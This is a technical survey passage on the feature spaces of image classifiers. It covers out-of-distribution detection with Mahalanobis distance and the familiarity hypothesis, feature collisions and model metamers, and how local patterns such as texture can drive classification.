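The ignored part lies at right angles to every row of the readout's weights, so it adds nothing to any logit. A network with 512 features and ten classes has at most ten used directions, which leaves at least 502 ignored ones. A ResNet-50 for ImageNet, with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, has at least 1,048 ignored directions. A vision transformer with 768 features and 1,000 classes may have none, though some directions may have very little effect on the logits.

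We can see what this means for detection by adding a third feature, with a weight of zero for every class, to the three-class example. The training images of class 1 have average features (2, 0, 0). The features vary independently around this average, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The results for three new images follow.

| Features | Logits | Softmax confidence | Distance to class mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
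|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0.1) | 2, −1, −1 | 0.91 | 0.1 | 1 |
| (2, 0, 1) | 2, −1, −1 | 0.91 | 1 | 100 |
| (3, 0, 0) | 3, −1.5, −1.5 | 0.98 | 1 | 4 |

The first two images have identical logits, so any score computed from the logits is the same for both, even though only the first has features like those of the training images.

The last column measures distance relative to the spread of the training features. For a class with mean μ_k, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

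M_k(h) = (h − μ_k) · Σ⁻¹(h − μ_k),

where the table Σ describes how much the features vary within classes and how they vary together. When they vary independently, as here, one divides each difference by that feature's standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. The last two images are equally far from the class mean in the ordinary sense. But a shift of 1 is two standard deviations in the first feature and ten in the third.

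The detector measures the distance from an image's features to the nearest class mean and flags the image if that distance exceeds a threshold. If the training features follow bell curves, 95% of them have a squared distance below about 7.8 in this example. With 7.8 as the threshold for squared distance, the detector flags only (2, 0, 1), which the classifier assigns to class 1 with 91% confidence. The detector would miss an unfamiliar image whose features matched the training features in all three coordinates.

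### Measured positions

Abrahao compared where several kinds of image lie, on average, in the CIFAR-10 network's feature space. The table gives the length of the features, measured from the average of all classes and divided by the length for training images. It also gives their cosine with the nearest class mean and the length of their component outside the main directions of the training features.

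| Images | Relative length | Cosine with nearest mean | Length outside the main directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 1.000 | 0.958 | 0.96 |
| Unfamiliar, similar to training images | 0.836 | 0.719 | 1.24 |
| Unfamiliar, very different | 0.761 | 0.699 | 1.37 |

In a perfectly collapsed network with ten classes, a point halfway between two class means has a cosine of 0.67 with each. The typical unfamiliar image therefore lands between the clusters. Its feature vector is shorter overall than a training image's, as Kang and colleagues also found, but the part outside the main directions is 29% to 43% longer. Both differences could help a detector, but they are averages for one network, and individual images may lie elsewhere.

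Training can also change where the features of unfamiliar images land. Abrahao tested PFS, a 2025 method that shows a network additional images during training and pushes their features into the ignored directions. Afterwards, only 7.3% of the squared length of unfamiliar images' features remained in the used directions. Softmax confidence detected unfamiliar images better, scoring 93.8% compared with 88.0% after ordinary training (guessing gives 50%). But a detector based on the distance to nearby training features fell from 90.6% to 14.4%, so it usually rated unfamiliar images as more familiar than real test images.

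Abrahao attributes the failure to the right angle between the training features and the unfamiliar ones. If the training features have length r and the unfamiliar ones length s, the distance between them is √(r² + s²), whatever the class. This can't be the whole explanation, because that distance is at least r, which is large compared with distances inside a tight cluster. Familiar test images must have been even farther from their neighbours for the detector to do worse than chance.

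### Why distance works better for some networks

*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) tests distance-based detectors on a range of pretrained vision transformers. It uses ImageNet for the familiar images and five other collections, including one of textures and one of plants and animals, for the unfamiliar ones. The table gives the miss rate (the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar when the detector is set to accept 95% of familiar ones) for three of the networks and the average for twelve.

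| Score | ViT, ImageNet only | ViT, larger collection first | Large ViT, larger collection first | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 56.5% | 53.7% | 44.8% | 52.7% |
| Largest logit | 50.4% | 40.7% | 29.8% | 53.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 45.7% | 35.7% | 25.3% | 37.2% |
| Mahalanobis, features scaled to length 1 | 45.4% | 38.7% | 28.2% | 36.0% |

Mahalanobis distance did much better than the class scores on average, but still missed more than a third of the unfamiliar images. The miss rate depended heavily on the network. Some of the advantage of pretraining may come from pretraining data that included images of the supposedly unfamiliar objects, a problem Hendrycks and colleagues warned about with ImageNet-O.

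Janiak and colleagues looked for an explanation in the features of familiar images alone. They estimated how many directions the features vary in around a typical point, using its 50 nearest neighbours. They also measured how steeply the spread within a class falls from its widest direction to its narrowest. Networks with a low product of these two numbers tended to have low miss rates. They reason that tight clusters make up for features that vary in few directions, and that features that vary in many directions give an unfamiliar image more ways to stand out.

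In one transformer, the directions with the least variation, like the third feature in the example above, contributed most to detecting unfamiliar images. But a large average difference between familiar and unfamiliar images wasn't enough for good detection. One version of the BEiTv2 network had larger differences than another in many directions but detected unfamiliar images no better, presumably because the distances of individual familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped.

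The team then used the product to choose how to rescale the features. They divided each feature list h by |h|^β, where β = 0 leaves it unchanged and β = 1 gives every list the length 1. Choosing β separately for each network, without using any unfamiliar images, lowered the average miss rate from 37.2% to 35.3%. However, the β chosen with their rule puts the product at a peak for some networks and at a low point for others. The product is therefore a useful indicator, but a lower product is not always better when rescaling the features of a single network.

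In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) compared a much wider range of scores. They used convolutional networks (the family that includes AlexNet and ResNet) and a vision transformer, with familiar images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a small version of ImageNet. They used CLIP's features to sort the unfamiliar collections into near, middle and far. For each score, they discarded the least trusted answers step by step and measured how many errors remained, counting every answer about an unfamiliar image as an error.

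Scores based on class probabilities were best at finding ordinary mistakes on familiar images, for both the convolutional networks and the transformer. For images far from the training data, the best scores on the convolutional networks used geometry, such as the distance to the decision boundary or to nearby training features. On the transformer, scores based on the size of gradients performed well, as did those based on the error in rebuilding an image's features from the main patterns of variation in the training features. But the convolutional networks were trained from scratch, while the transformer was pretrained and then fine-tuned, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the design or the pretraining made the difference.

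### When the ignored directions empty out

Distance can reveal an unfamiliar image only if the network still computes something that distinguishes it from the training images. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Class Subspace* that training on images of a single kind removes much of this information. If every training image is a satellite picture, the properties that satellite pictures share don't help to tell a forest from a river. Representing those properties therefore doesn't reduce the loss, even though they distinguish a satellite picture from a photograph of a cat.

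Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on eight image collections, including satellite pictures, tissue samples, food and yoga poses. They measured the effective rank of the features, which is r when the variation is spread evenly over r directions. Although the networks had 2,048 features, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes for six of the collections. It was about 62 times the number of classes for rocks and 13 times for garbage, which they attribute to the great variety within each class. On some of the collections, detectors of unfamiliar images missed more than half of them, even when the images were very different from the training images.

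Their theory covers the case where unfamiliar images resemble familiar ones in the main directions and both vary little in the others. In this case, detectors based on logits and on distance both do badly. Mahalanobis distance could do better because it magnifies differences in directions with little variation, but engineers usually add a constant to all the variances to keep the calculation stable, which limits the magnification. In the three-feature example, adding 0.25 to each variance would cut the squared distance of (2, 0, 1) from 100 to 3.8.

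Yang and colleagues found a small amount of the missing information. In 28 of 30 training runs on the six collapsed collections, unfamiliar images had more of their features outside the main directions than familiar images did, but the difference was too small for standard detectors to use well.

If collapse causes the problem, increasing it should make detection worse. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding a loss term that pulls each image's features towards its class centre. Accuracy on familiar images rose, but the average detection score fell from 94.8% to 93.7%. This drop fits the prediction, but it is small and comes from a single network design.

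### The familiarity hypothesis

Many detectors flag images whose largest logit is low, and they often work about as well as more elaborate methods. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) proposed in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that these detectors work mainly because unfamiliar images lack familiar features, not because they contain new ones. A network trained on dogs but not cats might respond to a cat's fur but not detect a dog's muzzle. The dog logit is then lower than usual, even if the network has no features specific to cats.

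As a first test, they trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, then showed it images from all ten. Images from the six known classes activated about ten features above a level of 1, while images from the other four classes activated only about six.

Dietterich and Guyer ran a second experiment to check whether the missing features depended on the object or on its background. They trained a network on eight kinds of object, including dogs, trains and boats, and held out seven others, including cats, buses and sofas, as novel classes. They blurred the object in each photograph of a known class and recorded how every feature changed. A feature that weakened must have depended on the object. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to each logit, by multiplying the feature by its weight, and compared the contributions in novel images with the average for known ones.

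For the image with the lowest maximum logit, object features with positive weights lowered the logit by 6.2. Features that count against the class and normally weaken when the object is visible lowered it by another 1.1. The other two types of feature, which would have to contribute if the classifier were detecting novelty itself, together accounted for less than 0.2. Across all 857 novel images, object features with positive weights explained nearly all the variation in the score.

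This is good evidence about detectors that use the largest logit, but it can't show that the features contain no sign of novelty, because a feature with a weight near zero barely affects the logit however strongly it responds. In the novel images with the highest logits, familiar object features were even more active than in the average known image. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the result a "familiarity trap", in which a new class that closely resembles a known one gets high confidence. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023) confirmed another prediction of the hypothesis, that small deliberate changes to an image easily raise its largest logit.

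*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) responded with a detector that adds a second score, for parts of the image that the network does not represent meaningfully. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, looked for the missing information in the features. They accept that logit-based detectors respond to the absence of familiar features, and attribute this to small weights in the readout. A small weight keeps a feature that matters for other classes from disturbing a given class's score, but it also hides unusual values of that feature in unknown objects.

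Their score therefore uses both the features F and the products of features and weights for the predicted class, H. It joins the two into one long list C and compares this with the average list C̄ for that class:

score = λ × ½(1 + cosine of C and C̄),

where λ is the largest logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the three-feature example, the products for class 1 are (2, 0, 0) for both of the first two images, but their features differ in the third place.

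Rabinowitz and colleagues illustrate this with one ImageNet class in a large transformer. They compared 40 images of the class with the unknown images that the network most confidently assigned to it. The logits averaged 8.96 for the known images and 8.14 for the unknown ones, while the new scores averaged 0.65 and 0.37. These averages don't show how much the individual scores overlap, but the team also reports significant improvements over earlier methods on five network designs. The result limits the familiarity hypothesis to detectors that rely on logits. *COSTARR* also points to networks in which unknown objects have longer features than known ones, so novel objects don't always have shorter features. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) still treats logits as measures of familiarity, citing Dietterich and Guyer, to detect new species and activities in images.

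### Do these detectors answer the right question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, reject the whole approach of using a classifier's logits or features to detect out-of-distribution images. Detectors based on logits measure whether the network is unsure which known class to choose, while those based on features measure whether the features are unusual for the network. Both differ from whether the image comes from somewhere other than the training data, and a network that learned only to separate known classes may lack the information to determine that.

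In one experiment, researchers trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and the features of the two overlapped heavily. Mahalanobis distance got a detection score of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Detectors based on logits can also mistake known classes for unknown ones. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so the network's predictions for them are appropriately uncertain. When the researchers compared these photographs with images of unknown classes, logit-based detectors scored only about 60%.

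To find out how well any detector could do, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Real detectors are never trained on the unfamiliar images they will have to detect. Even this classifier made errors on difficult collections, and for the largest network, a version of DINOv2, the error was above 5%. A different kind of detector could make fewer errors, although Li and colleagues call this error irreducible. For example, if unfamiliar images lie in the middle of a ring of clusters, no flat boundary can separate them from all the clusters, but a distance-based detector can. The 5% is therefore an estimate of how much familiar and unfamiliar images overlap in feature space, and the true figure could be lower.

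A related problem is choosing which features a detector should examine. When the team used the unfamiliar images to choose the most helpful directions, Mahalanobis distance scored more than 10 points higher on average. But the directions that helped with one collection of images made detection worse on others.

The paper is also relevant to the suggestion by Nguyen and colleagues that a classifier could use p(x), the probability of the image itself. In its example, familiar points follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar points follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar points gives an unfamiliar point at 0.5 a higher density than a familiar one at −1.5, and its detection score is about 85.5%. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, ranks the points better and scores 92.1%. Knowing how common an image is among familiar images is therefore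 not enough without some idea of how common it is among unfamiliar ones.

Adding a class for everything else, as in the experiments with fooling images, can train a network to recognise images outside the known classes, but only images like the examples used. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the additional class. It recognised that bottles and cans belonged to neither known class, but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

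These results show that a detector cannot recover information that the features lack. Detectors can still help. In the comparison by Janiak and colleagues, Mahalanobis distance had a miss rate of 37%, while random guessing would have had one of 95%. The objection is strongest for networks trained only on the known classes, and Li and colleagues themselves recommend pretraining on many more classes.

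Yang and colleagues tried to supply the missing information directly. They trained a network to classify images of a single kind and, at the same time, to reproduce the part of DINOv2's features that did not separate the known classes. For images of a different kind, this lowered the average miss rate by 11.6 percentage points for Mahalanobis distance and 12.9 for the nearest-neighbour detector, with no loss of accuracy. With DINOv2's own features, the miss rate was only 1.1% for such images, but 81.2% for new classes of the same kind, such as a type of tissue left out of training.

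## How can images that look nothing alike receive the same features?

In the experiment with airplanes, cats and trucks, the network gave dogs much the same features as cats, which they resemble. Researchers have also made images that have nearly the same features as a photograph but look completely different from it. Most classifiers compute far fewer features than an image has pixel values, so some information about the image is unavoidably lost.

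### Counting the ignored directions

A ResNet-50 turns 150,528 pixel values into 2,048 features. A very small change to the image affects a feature only if part of the change lies along that feature's gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. A change at right angles to all 2,048 gradients therefore affects none of the features. In symbols,

h(x + εv) ≈ h(x) + ε Jv,

where x is the image, v the direction of the change, ε its size, and J a table with one gradient per row. The features stay the same whenever Jv = 0. The rows of J span at most 2,048 directions, which leaves at least 150,528 − 2,048 = 148,480 independent directions in which the image can change.

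This holds at any image where the network is differentiable, but only to first order. Over longer distances, the gradients change direction and the features start to change. In a ReLU network, the features don't change at all until the image leaves its flat-sided region of input space. In the toy network for two-pixel images, for example, brightening both pixels equally turns (60, 20) into (200, 160) and leaves the feature at 40.

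A second count, which doesn't use gradients, shows that many images must share the same features. With 8 bits per pixel value, there are 2 to the power of 1,204,224 possible images. If the computer stores each feature in 32 bits, there are at most 2 to the power of 65,536 lists of features. On average, at least 2 to the power of 1,138,688 images share each list that occurs. Nearly all possible images look like static, though, and the count doesn't prove that any two photographs share a list.

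Neither count applies to every layer. The first layer of a ResNet-50 outputs 802,816 numbers, more than the image contains, so it could in principle preserve every detail. The last convolutional layer outputs 2,048 numbers at each of 49 positions, or 100,352 in total. The network then averages each of the 2,048 numbers over the 49 positions to get its features.

Two inputs that produce the same output are called a collision, and collisions can occur even in untrained networks. *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (2025) studies networks with random weights whose inputs are lists of +1 and −1. Some pairs of inputs that differ in a given share of their entries collide as long as the ratio of outputs to inputs stays below a threshold. *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets* (2026) gives an efficient way to find such pairs when there are far fewer outputs than inputs and each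 unit's output stops changing once its input passes some value. The method finds two inputs that both push every unit into this flat range, so their outputs match. This is easier than finding an input that matches a chosen photograph.

### Wanted and unwanted losses

A classifier has to ignore some differences between images, such as whether a cat sits further to the left or in dimmer light. Averaging the network's responses over positions helps it ignore where the cat is, because when a pattern moves and the response moves with it, the average stays the same. Engineers also train networks on shifted and recoloured copies of each photograph with the label unchanged, which favours features that are similar for all the copies.

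Features can lose more than differences of this kind, because the usual training loss penalises a network for treating two images alike only if both are in the training set with different labels. Other information, such as the properties that all satellite pictures share, can disappear without increasing the loss, even if people would consider it essential.

### Regions of matching images

*Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets* (Li, Zhang and Malik, 2019) showed that ReLU units add to this freedom. If a unit outputs zero for a target image, its value before the ReLU can be any negative number without affecting later layers.

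For example, a layer might have two inputs, a and b, and three units that compute a, b − 4 and 1 − b. For the input (5, 2), these values are 5, −2 and −1, which ReLU turns into 5, 0 and 0. Every input with a = 5 and b between 1 and 4 gives the same output, and these inputs form a line segment. In general, inputs that give the same output must have the same weighted sum at each active unit, but their sums at the inactive units can take any value at or below zero. If a layer has d inputs and N₊ < d active units, the inputs that give the same output form a convex polytope in a space of at least d − N₊ dimensions.

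In the first layer the inputs are pixels, so each point of the polytope is an image. In later layers the inputs are the previous layer's outputs, and some points may not correspond to any image. Li and colleagues therefore searched over images directly. To find one corner of a polytope, they picked a unit that is inactive for the target and looked for an image that made its value as negative as possible, while keeping the other inactive units near zero and the active units close to their values for the target. Repeating this with other units gives more corners, and any mixture of the corners should also match the target.

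They first tried this on a small network for handwritten digits, with a 7 as the target. When the search started from a different digit, none of the five corners looked like a 7. They then used VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier from 2014, and matched an inner layer called fc6. Because differences between the corners were hard to see, they also ran a version that could only combine patches of real photographs. In each experiment, they ran the network on 2,000 random mixtures of the corners, and all 2,000 got the target's label.

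| Starting image and target | Confidence for the target | Average for the mixtures | Distance between corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another digit, matched to a 7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 13% |
| A photograph, matched to another photograph | 0.993 | 0.995 | 13% |
| Patches from a church, matched to the church | 0.952 | 0.877 | 23% |
| Patches from a church, matched to a cleaver | 0.999 | 0.800 | 26% |

The last column gives the distance as a percentage of the average distance between two images in the collection.

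The mixtures of five corners span at most four dimensions, so the test samples only a small part of each polytope. It also compares only labels and confidence, which can match even when the features differ. The lower confidence in the last two rows suggests the features matched less closely there.

Li and colleagues argue that more training data can't remove the polytopes, since they come from the ReLU function. This is right as long as a layer has fewer active units than inputs. But the weights determine which units are active and how large the polytope is, so training affects how different two images with the same features can look.

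### Changing the content without changing the logits

Searches like these find only approximate matches. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built a network in which the match is exact. Every step of the network is reversible, so its output has as many numbers as the image, and one can compute the image from the output. The first numbers are the logits, one per class. The classifier ignores the rest, which the paper calls nuisance variables.

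To make a new image, the team combined the logits of one photograph with the nuisance variables of another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second photograph but had exactly the logits of the first, and therefore the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network's error rate on ordinary test photographs was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% of VGG-19, a common network of the time. So the logits usually match the content of ordinary photographs, and the mismatch appears only in constructed images.

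People have to judge whether the content of such an image has changed. One test avoided this judgment by using artificial data. The two classes were points on two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10. A reversible network classified them with 100% accuracy, but researchers could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction.

The effect also occurs in networks that aren't reversible. The team used a gradient method to give images nearly the same logits as unrelated photographs in a ResNet-152. Matching 1,000 logits is a weaker condition than matching 2,048 features, because the features may differ in directions that don't affect the logits.

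Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Their argument uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. For the label y, the image x, the logits z_s and the nuisance variables z_n,

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s).

The last term measures how much information the nuisance variables add about the label once the logits are known. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of 3s and 8s, and every 3 but no 8 has a white dot in the corner. The label contains one bit of information, and the dot alone is enough to determine it. Once the logits reflect the dot, the digit's shape adds zero bits, so the loss can reach its minimum even if the logits ignore the shape.

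The team tested this by adding a single pixel to each handwritten training digit, whose position revealed the digit's class. A ResNet made no errors on the training images but misclassified 73.8% of test digits without the pixel, and the reversible network misclassified 57.1%.

They also proposed a different loss, which trains a second classifier to identify the class from the nuisance variables alone and trains the main network to make that classifier fail. This forces information about the class into the logits. It reduced the reversible network's error rate on digits without the extra pixel from 57.1% to 34.7%, which is still very high. On ordinary digits, changing the nuisance variables now altered only the style of the handwriting, which a classifier should ignore. However, the demonstration covers only digits, and the method relies on a reversible network to keep the ignored information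 accessible.

### Model metamers

Colour scientists use the word metamers for lights that look the same although they contain different wavelengths. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made the equivalent for networks. Their program starts from random noise and changes it over 24,000 steps to minimise

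|A − A′| / |A|,

where A lists the outputs of one layer for a photograph and A′ lists those for the new image. Nothing in the procedure pushes the image to look different from the photograph or to look natural.

The match is never perfect, so each metamer had to meet two conditions. The outputs for the metamer and the photograph had to be more similar, by three measures, than those of a million random pairs of training images. The network also had to put both images in the same one of 16 broad categories, such as bear, clock or truck.

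People then sorted the metamers into the same 16 categories. They saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a patch of noise. Random guessing would be right 6% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version of the test, people got about 89% of ordinary photographs right.

Metamers of the first layers looked much like the original photographs, and people recognised them. This fits the count above, since early layers output more numbers than the image contains. People recognised the metamers less often with each successive layer, and results for the last layers depended on how the network was trained.

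| Networks | How well people recognised late-layer metamers |
|---|---|
| Ten trained with labels, five of them on larger collections | Very poorly, in many cases near chance |
| Four trained without labels | Near chance at the last layers |
| Two trained on stylised images, to reduce reliance on texture | No better than with standard training |
| Adversarially trained | Clearly better, but worse than photographs |
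| AlexNet with smoother downsampling | Much better at middle layers, little better at the last |

The networks in the second row were trained without class labels and had the same problem, so cross-entropy training on labels can't be the only cause. These networks learn to give similar features to different crops and recolourings of one photograph. This training directly encourages some invariances, but evidently allows others too.

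Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable, whereas training with random changes of the same size did not. Resistance to adversarial examples does not seem to explain the improvement, because among 25 adversarially trained networks its correlation with metamer recognisability was weak (0.31) and not statistically significant. A network can also have one property without the other. It resists adversarial examples if images that look the same to people get the same label, and its metamers are recognisable if images with the same features look to people like the same kind of object.

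Feather and colleagues could not rule out that people have similar blind spots of their own, because nobody can read out a person's inner responses and match an image to them. They consider this explanation less likely, since changes to training and design made the networks' metamers more recognisable.

In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) have begun to measure human metamers directly. Their program alters a photograph in nine ways derived from the features of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. After each trial, it adjusts the size of the change depending on whether the participant could tell the altered image from the original. People were less sensitive to changes based on the network's early layers than on its late layers. The method measures how much a given photograph can change before people notice, so it can't yet show whether two images that look nothing alike to one person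 could look the same to another.

### Are the ignored differences shared between networks?

If two networks ignored the same differences between images, a metamer made for one would also have nearly the same features as the photograph in the other, and both would give it the same label. Feather and colleagues tested this by showing each network's metamers to the others. 28 other networks generally failed to recognise metamers made from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50. Networks also generally failed to recognise the metamers of other networks trained without labels, but recognised those of adversarially trained networks more often. Across 219 layers of various networks, the metamers that people recognised were mostly those that other networks also recognised. The team concluded that each network has invariances of its own in addition to those the task requires.

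Different networks still ignore many of the same directions. Two networks with 2,048 features each have a total of 4,096 gradients at any image, which leaves at least 146,432 directions that both ignore. At most 2,048 of the directions that the first network ignores can affect the second. But a metamer that starts from noise differs from the photograph in almost every direction, including the ones that affect only the second network, which may respond strongly to them.

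Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, searched for images whose features match a photograph's in three or four networks at once, switching to the next network every ten steps. They matched layers at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth, and measured how often about 25 other networks recognised the resulting images. For late layers, the average recognition rate was 42%, with wide variation, whereas most of their previous experiments had stayed below 20%.

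Some improvement is expected, because each additional network further limits how far the image can depart from the photograph. The improvement also depended on the type of network. Sets of convolutional networks produced late-layer metamers that other networks recognised well, but sets of ordinary vision transformers did not. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often failed to recognise. The team judged natural appearance with automatic measures rather than by testing people.

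The search method also affects which matching images are found. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compares metamers with images from a gradient-free search for large changes that have little effect on a network's response. The metamers were much closer to the original photographs, but for late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised them far less often than the search's images. An unrecognisable metamer proves that some images matching a network's features are unrecognisable, but not that most are. Feather and colleagues likewise warn that their method may not sample the matching images evenly.

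The dotted images from the fooling experiments are a looser match. In DINOv3, their median cosine similarity to the average features of the target class was 0.64, slightly above the 0.61 for real photographs of that class. But a cosine of 0.64 is an angle of about 50 degrees, so a dotted image and a photograph can both be this close to the average and have quite different features. Gupta and colleagues also found that matching the features of a single photograph in OpenCLIP was much harder than matching those of a caption. An image can therefore be in a class region without matching the features of any photograph there.

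Networks also differ in which details of ordinary photographs they ignore. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) searched a large image collection for pairs whose similarity was above 0.8 in CLIP but below 0.5 in DINO, an earlier relative of DINOv3, and for pairs with the opposite result. CLIP tended to group images that showed the same type of object or contained the same text, even when their style or setting differed. DINO's groupings depended more on visual resemblance. CLIP learned from captions, which often name the object but seldom describe every visual detail, so its training did less to encourage features that preserve those details.

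## Why can a few patterns be enough to place an image in a class?

A photograph of a baseball usually shows a round white ball with red stitching, and perhaps a glove or some grass. In one of the fooling images of 2014, red stitching on white was enough for the classifier to label the image a baseball. This can happen because the readout adds up evidence for each class. The sum depends on how an object's parts fit together only if some feature already reflects that arrangement.

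### Evidence that adds up

Suppose four features respond to stitching, a round outline, a glove and grass, and their weights for "baseball" are 3, 2, 1 and 1. A photograph in which every feature equals 1 gets a logit of 7. A pattern full of stitching, with the first feature at 4 and the others at 0, gets 12. The missing outline, glove and grass lower the logit by 4, but the extra stitching raises it by 9.

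Features that come straight out of ReLU units are never negative, so a missing pattern contributes zero to the logit. A feature can lower the logit only if it has a negative weight and responds to something in the image. Training produces a feature that penalizes stitching without a ball only if that feature helps to separate the training classes.

Repeating a pattern strengthens its effect because a ResNet-50 averages each feature over 49 positions in the image. If stitching produces a response of 10 at five positions and 0 elsewhere, the average is about 1. If stitching covers the whole image, the average rises to 10, which may be far higher than in any photograph of a baseball.

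The class must also score higher than every other class. If "rugby ball" had a weight of 4 for stitching, the same pattern would score 16 for that class and would no longer be labeled "baseball".

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a readout trained on CLIP's features that used only three features per class on average. The correct ImageNet class was among its five highest-scoring classes for 56.4% of images, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Some features supported whole groups of classes, such as dogs or string instruments. This accuracy is poor by modern standards, and ordinary readouts use many more features, but the result shows that an average of three features per class can carry a lot of information.

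### Classifying by small patches

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduces BagNet, a classifier that can use only local patterns. BagNet is a ResNet-50 modified so that each list of features depends on one small square of the image, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. It applies the same linear readout to the features of every square and averages the results, so the squares' positions relative to one another don't affect the classification. As Brendel and Bethge point out, five unconnected wheels would therefore carry more evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

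A 33-pixel square covers about 2% of the image. With squares of this size, the correct class was among the top five predictions for 87.6% of test images. With 17-pixel squares, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's.

BagNet only adds up evidence, so one can trace each label to particular squares of the image. The network often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. It recognised book jackets by their lettering, and so confused them with printed T-shirts. It mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple because a green cucumber in the picture had apple-like edges.

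However, no single square has to be decisive. Brendel and Bethge also replaced each square's evidence for a class with a yes or no, depending on whether it passed a threshold, and at some thresholds top-five accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 points. Much of BagNet's success therefore comes from counting the squares that contain even weak evidence for a class, and an image that repeats one predictive pattern can have many such squares.

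BagNet shows that local patterns are enough to classify most of ImageNet, but not that ordinary networks rely on them. In one of several tests of ordinary networks, Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs into textures that kept the local patterns but destroyed the overall shape. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the scrambled images hard to recognise. The scrambling method doesn't work for ResNets or DenseNets, so this test provides little evidence about them.

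Another test involved masking several separate parts of an image. In BagNet, if the parts are far enough apart, masking them all at once lowers a logit by exactly the sum of the drops from masking each part alone. VGG-16 came close to this rule for parts more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks departed from it more, so they combined distant parts in ways that a sum cannot express.

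The team also covered the 100 squares of 8 × 8 pixels that contributed most to a BagNet's prediction, about 13% of the image. VGG-16's average probability for the class it had originally predicted was then 0.15 to 0.19, depending on which BagNet was used to select the squares. For ResNet-152, it was 0.37 to 0.39. Ordinary networks thus depend on many of the same small areas as BagNets, but the deeper ones depend on them less.

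### Texture and shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used a program to make images that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. A ResNet-50 classified this image as an Indian elephant with 63.9% confidence.

The team showed 1,280 such images, many of them hard to recognise, to people and to four networks. When only answers that matched the shape or the texture are counted, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

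The preference for texture came largely from the training images. The researchers repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which left the outlines mostly intact but made texture useless for telling classes apart. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time. Local patterns were no longer enough to classify the images. A BagNet with 9-pixel squares had a top-five accuracy of 70.0% when trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on the repainted version.

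These results became the standard account of what convolutional networks learn. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues disputed that account in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They pointed out that the texture in the mixed images also contained colours and pieces of outline. It filled the background as well as the object, which favours texture in any network that averages over positions. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

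Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead of making two kinds conflict in the same image. They divided images into 3 × 3 or 6 × 6 tiles and shuffled the tiles, smoothed away fine texture while keeping strong edges, or removed the colour. Twenty people and a range of networks sorted the altered images into 16 categories. The table shows the share of their original accuracy that the people and networks kept.

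| Viewer | Large tiles shuffled | Small tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| Swin transformer | 92% | 71% | 91% | 94% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

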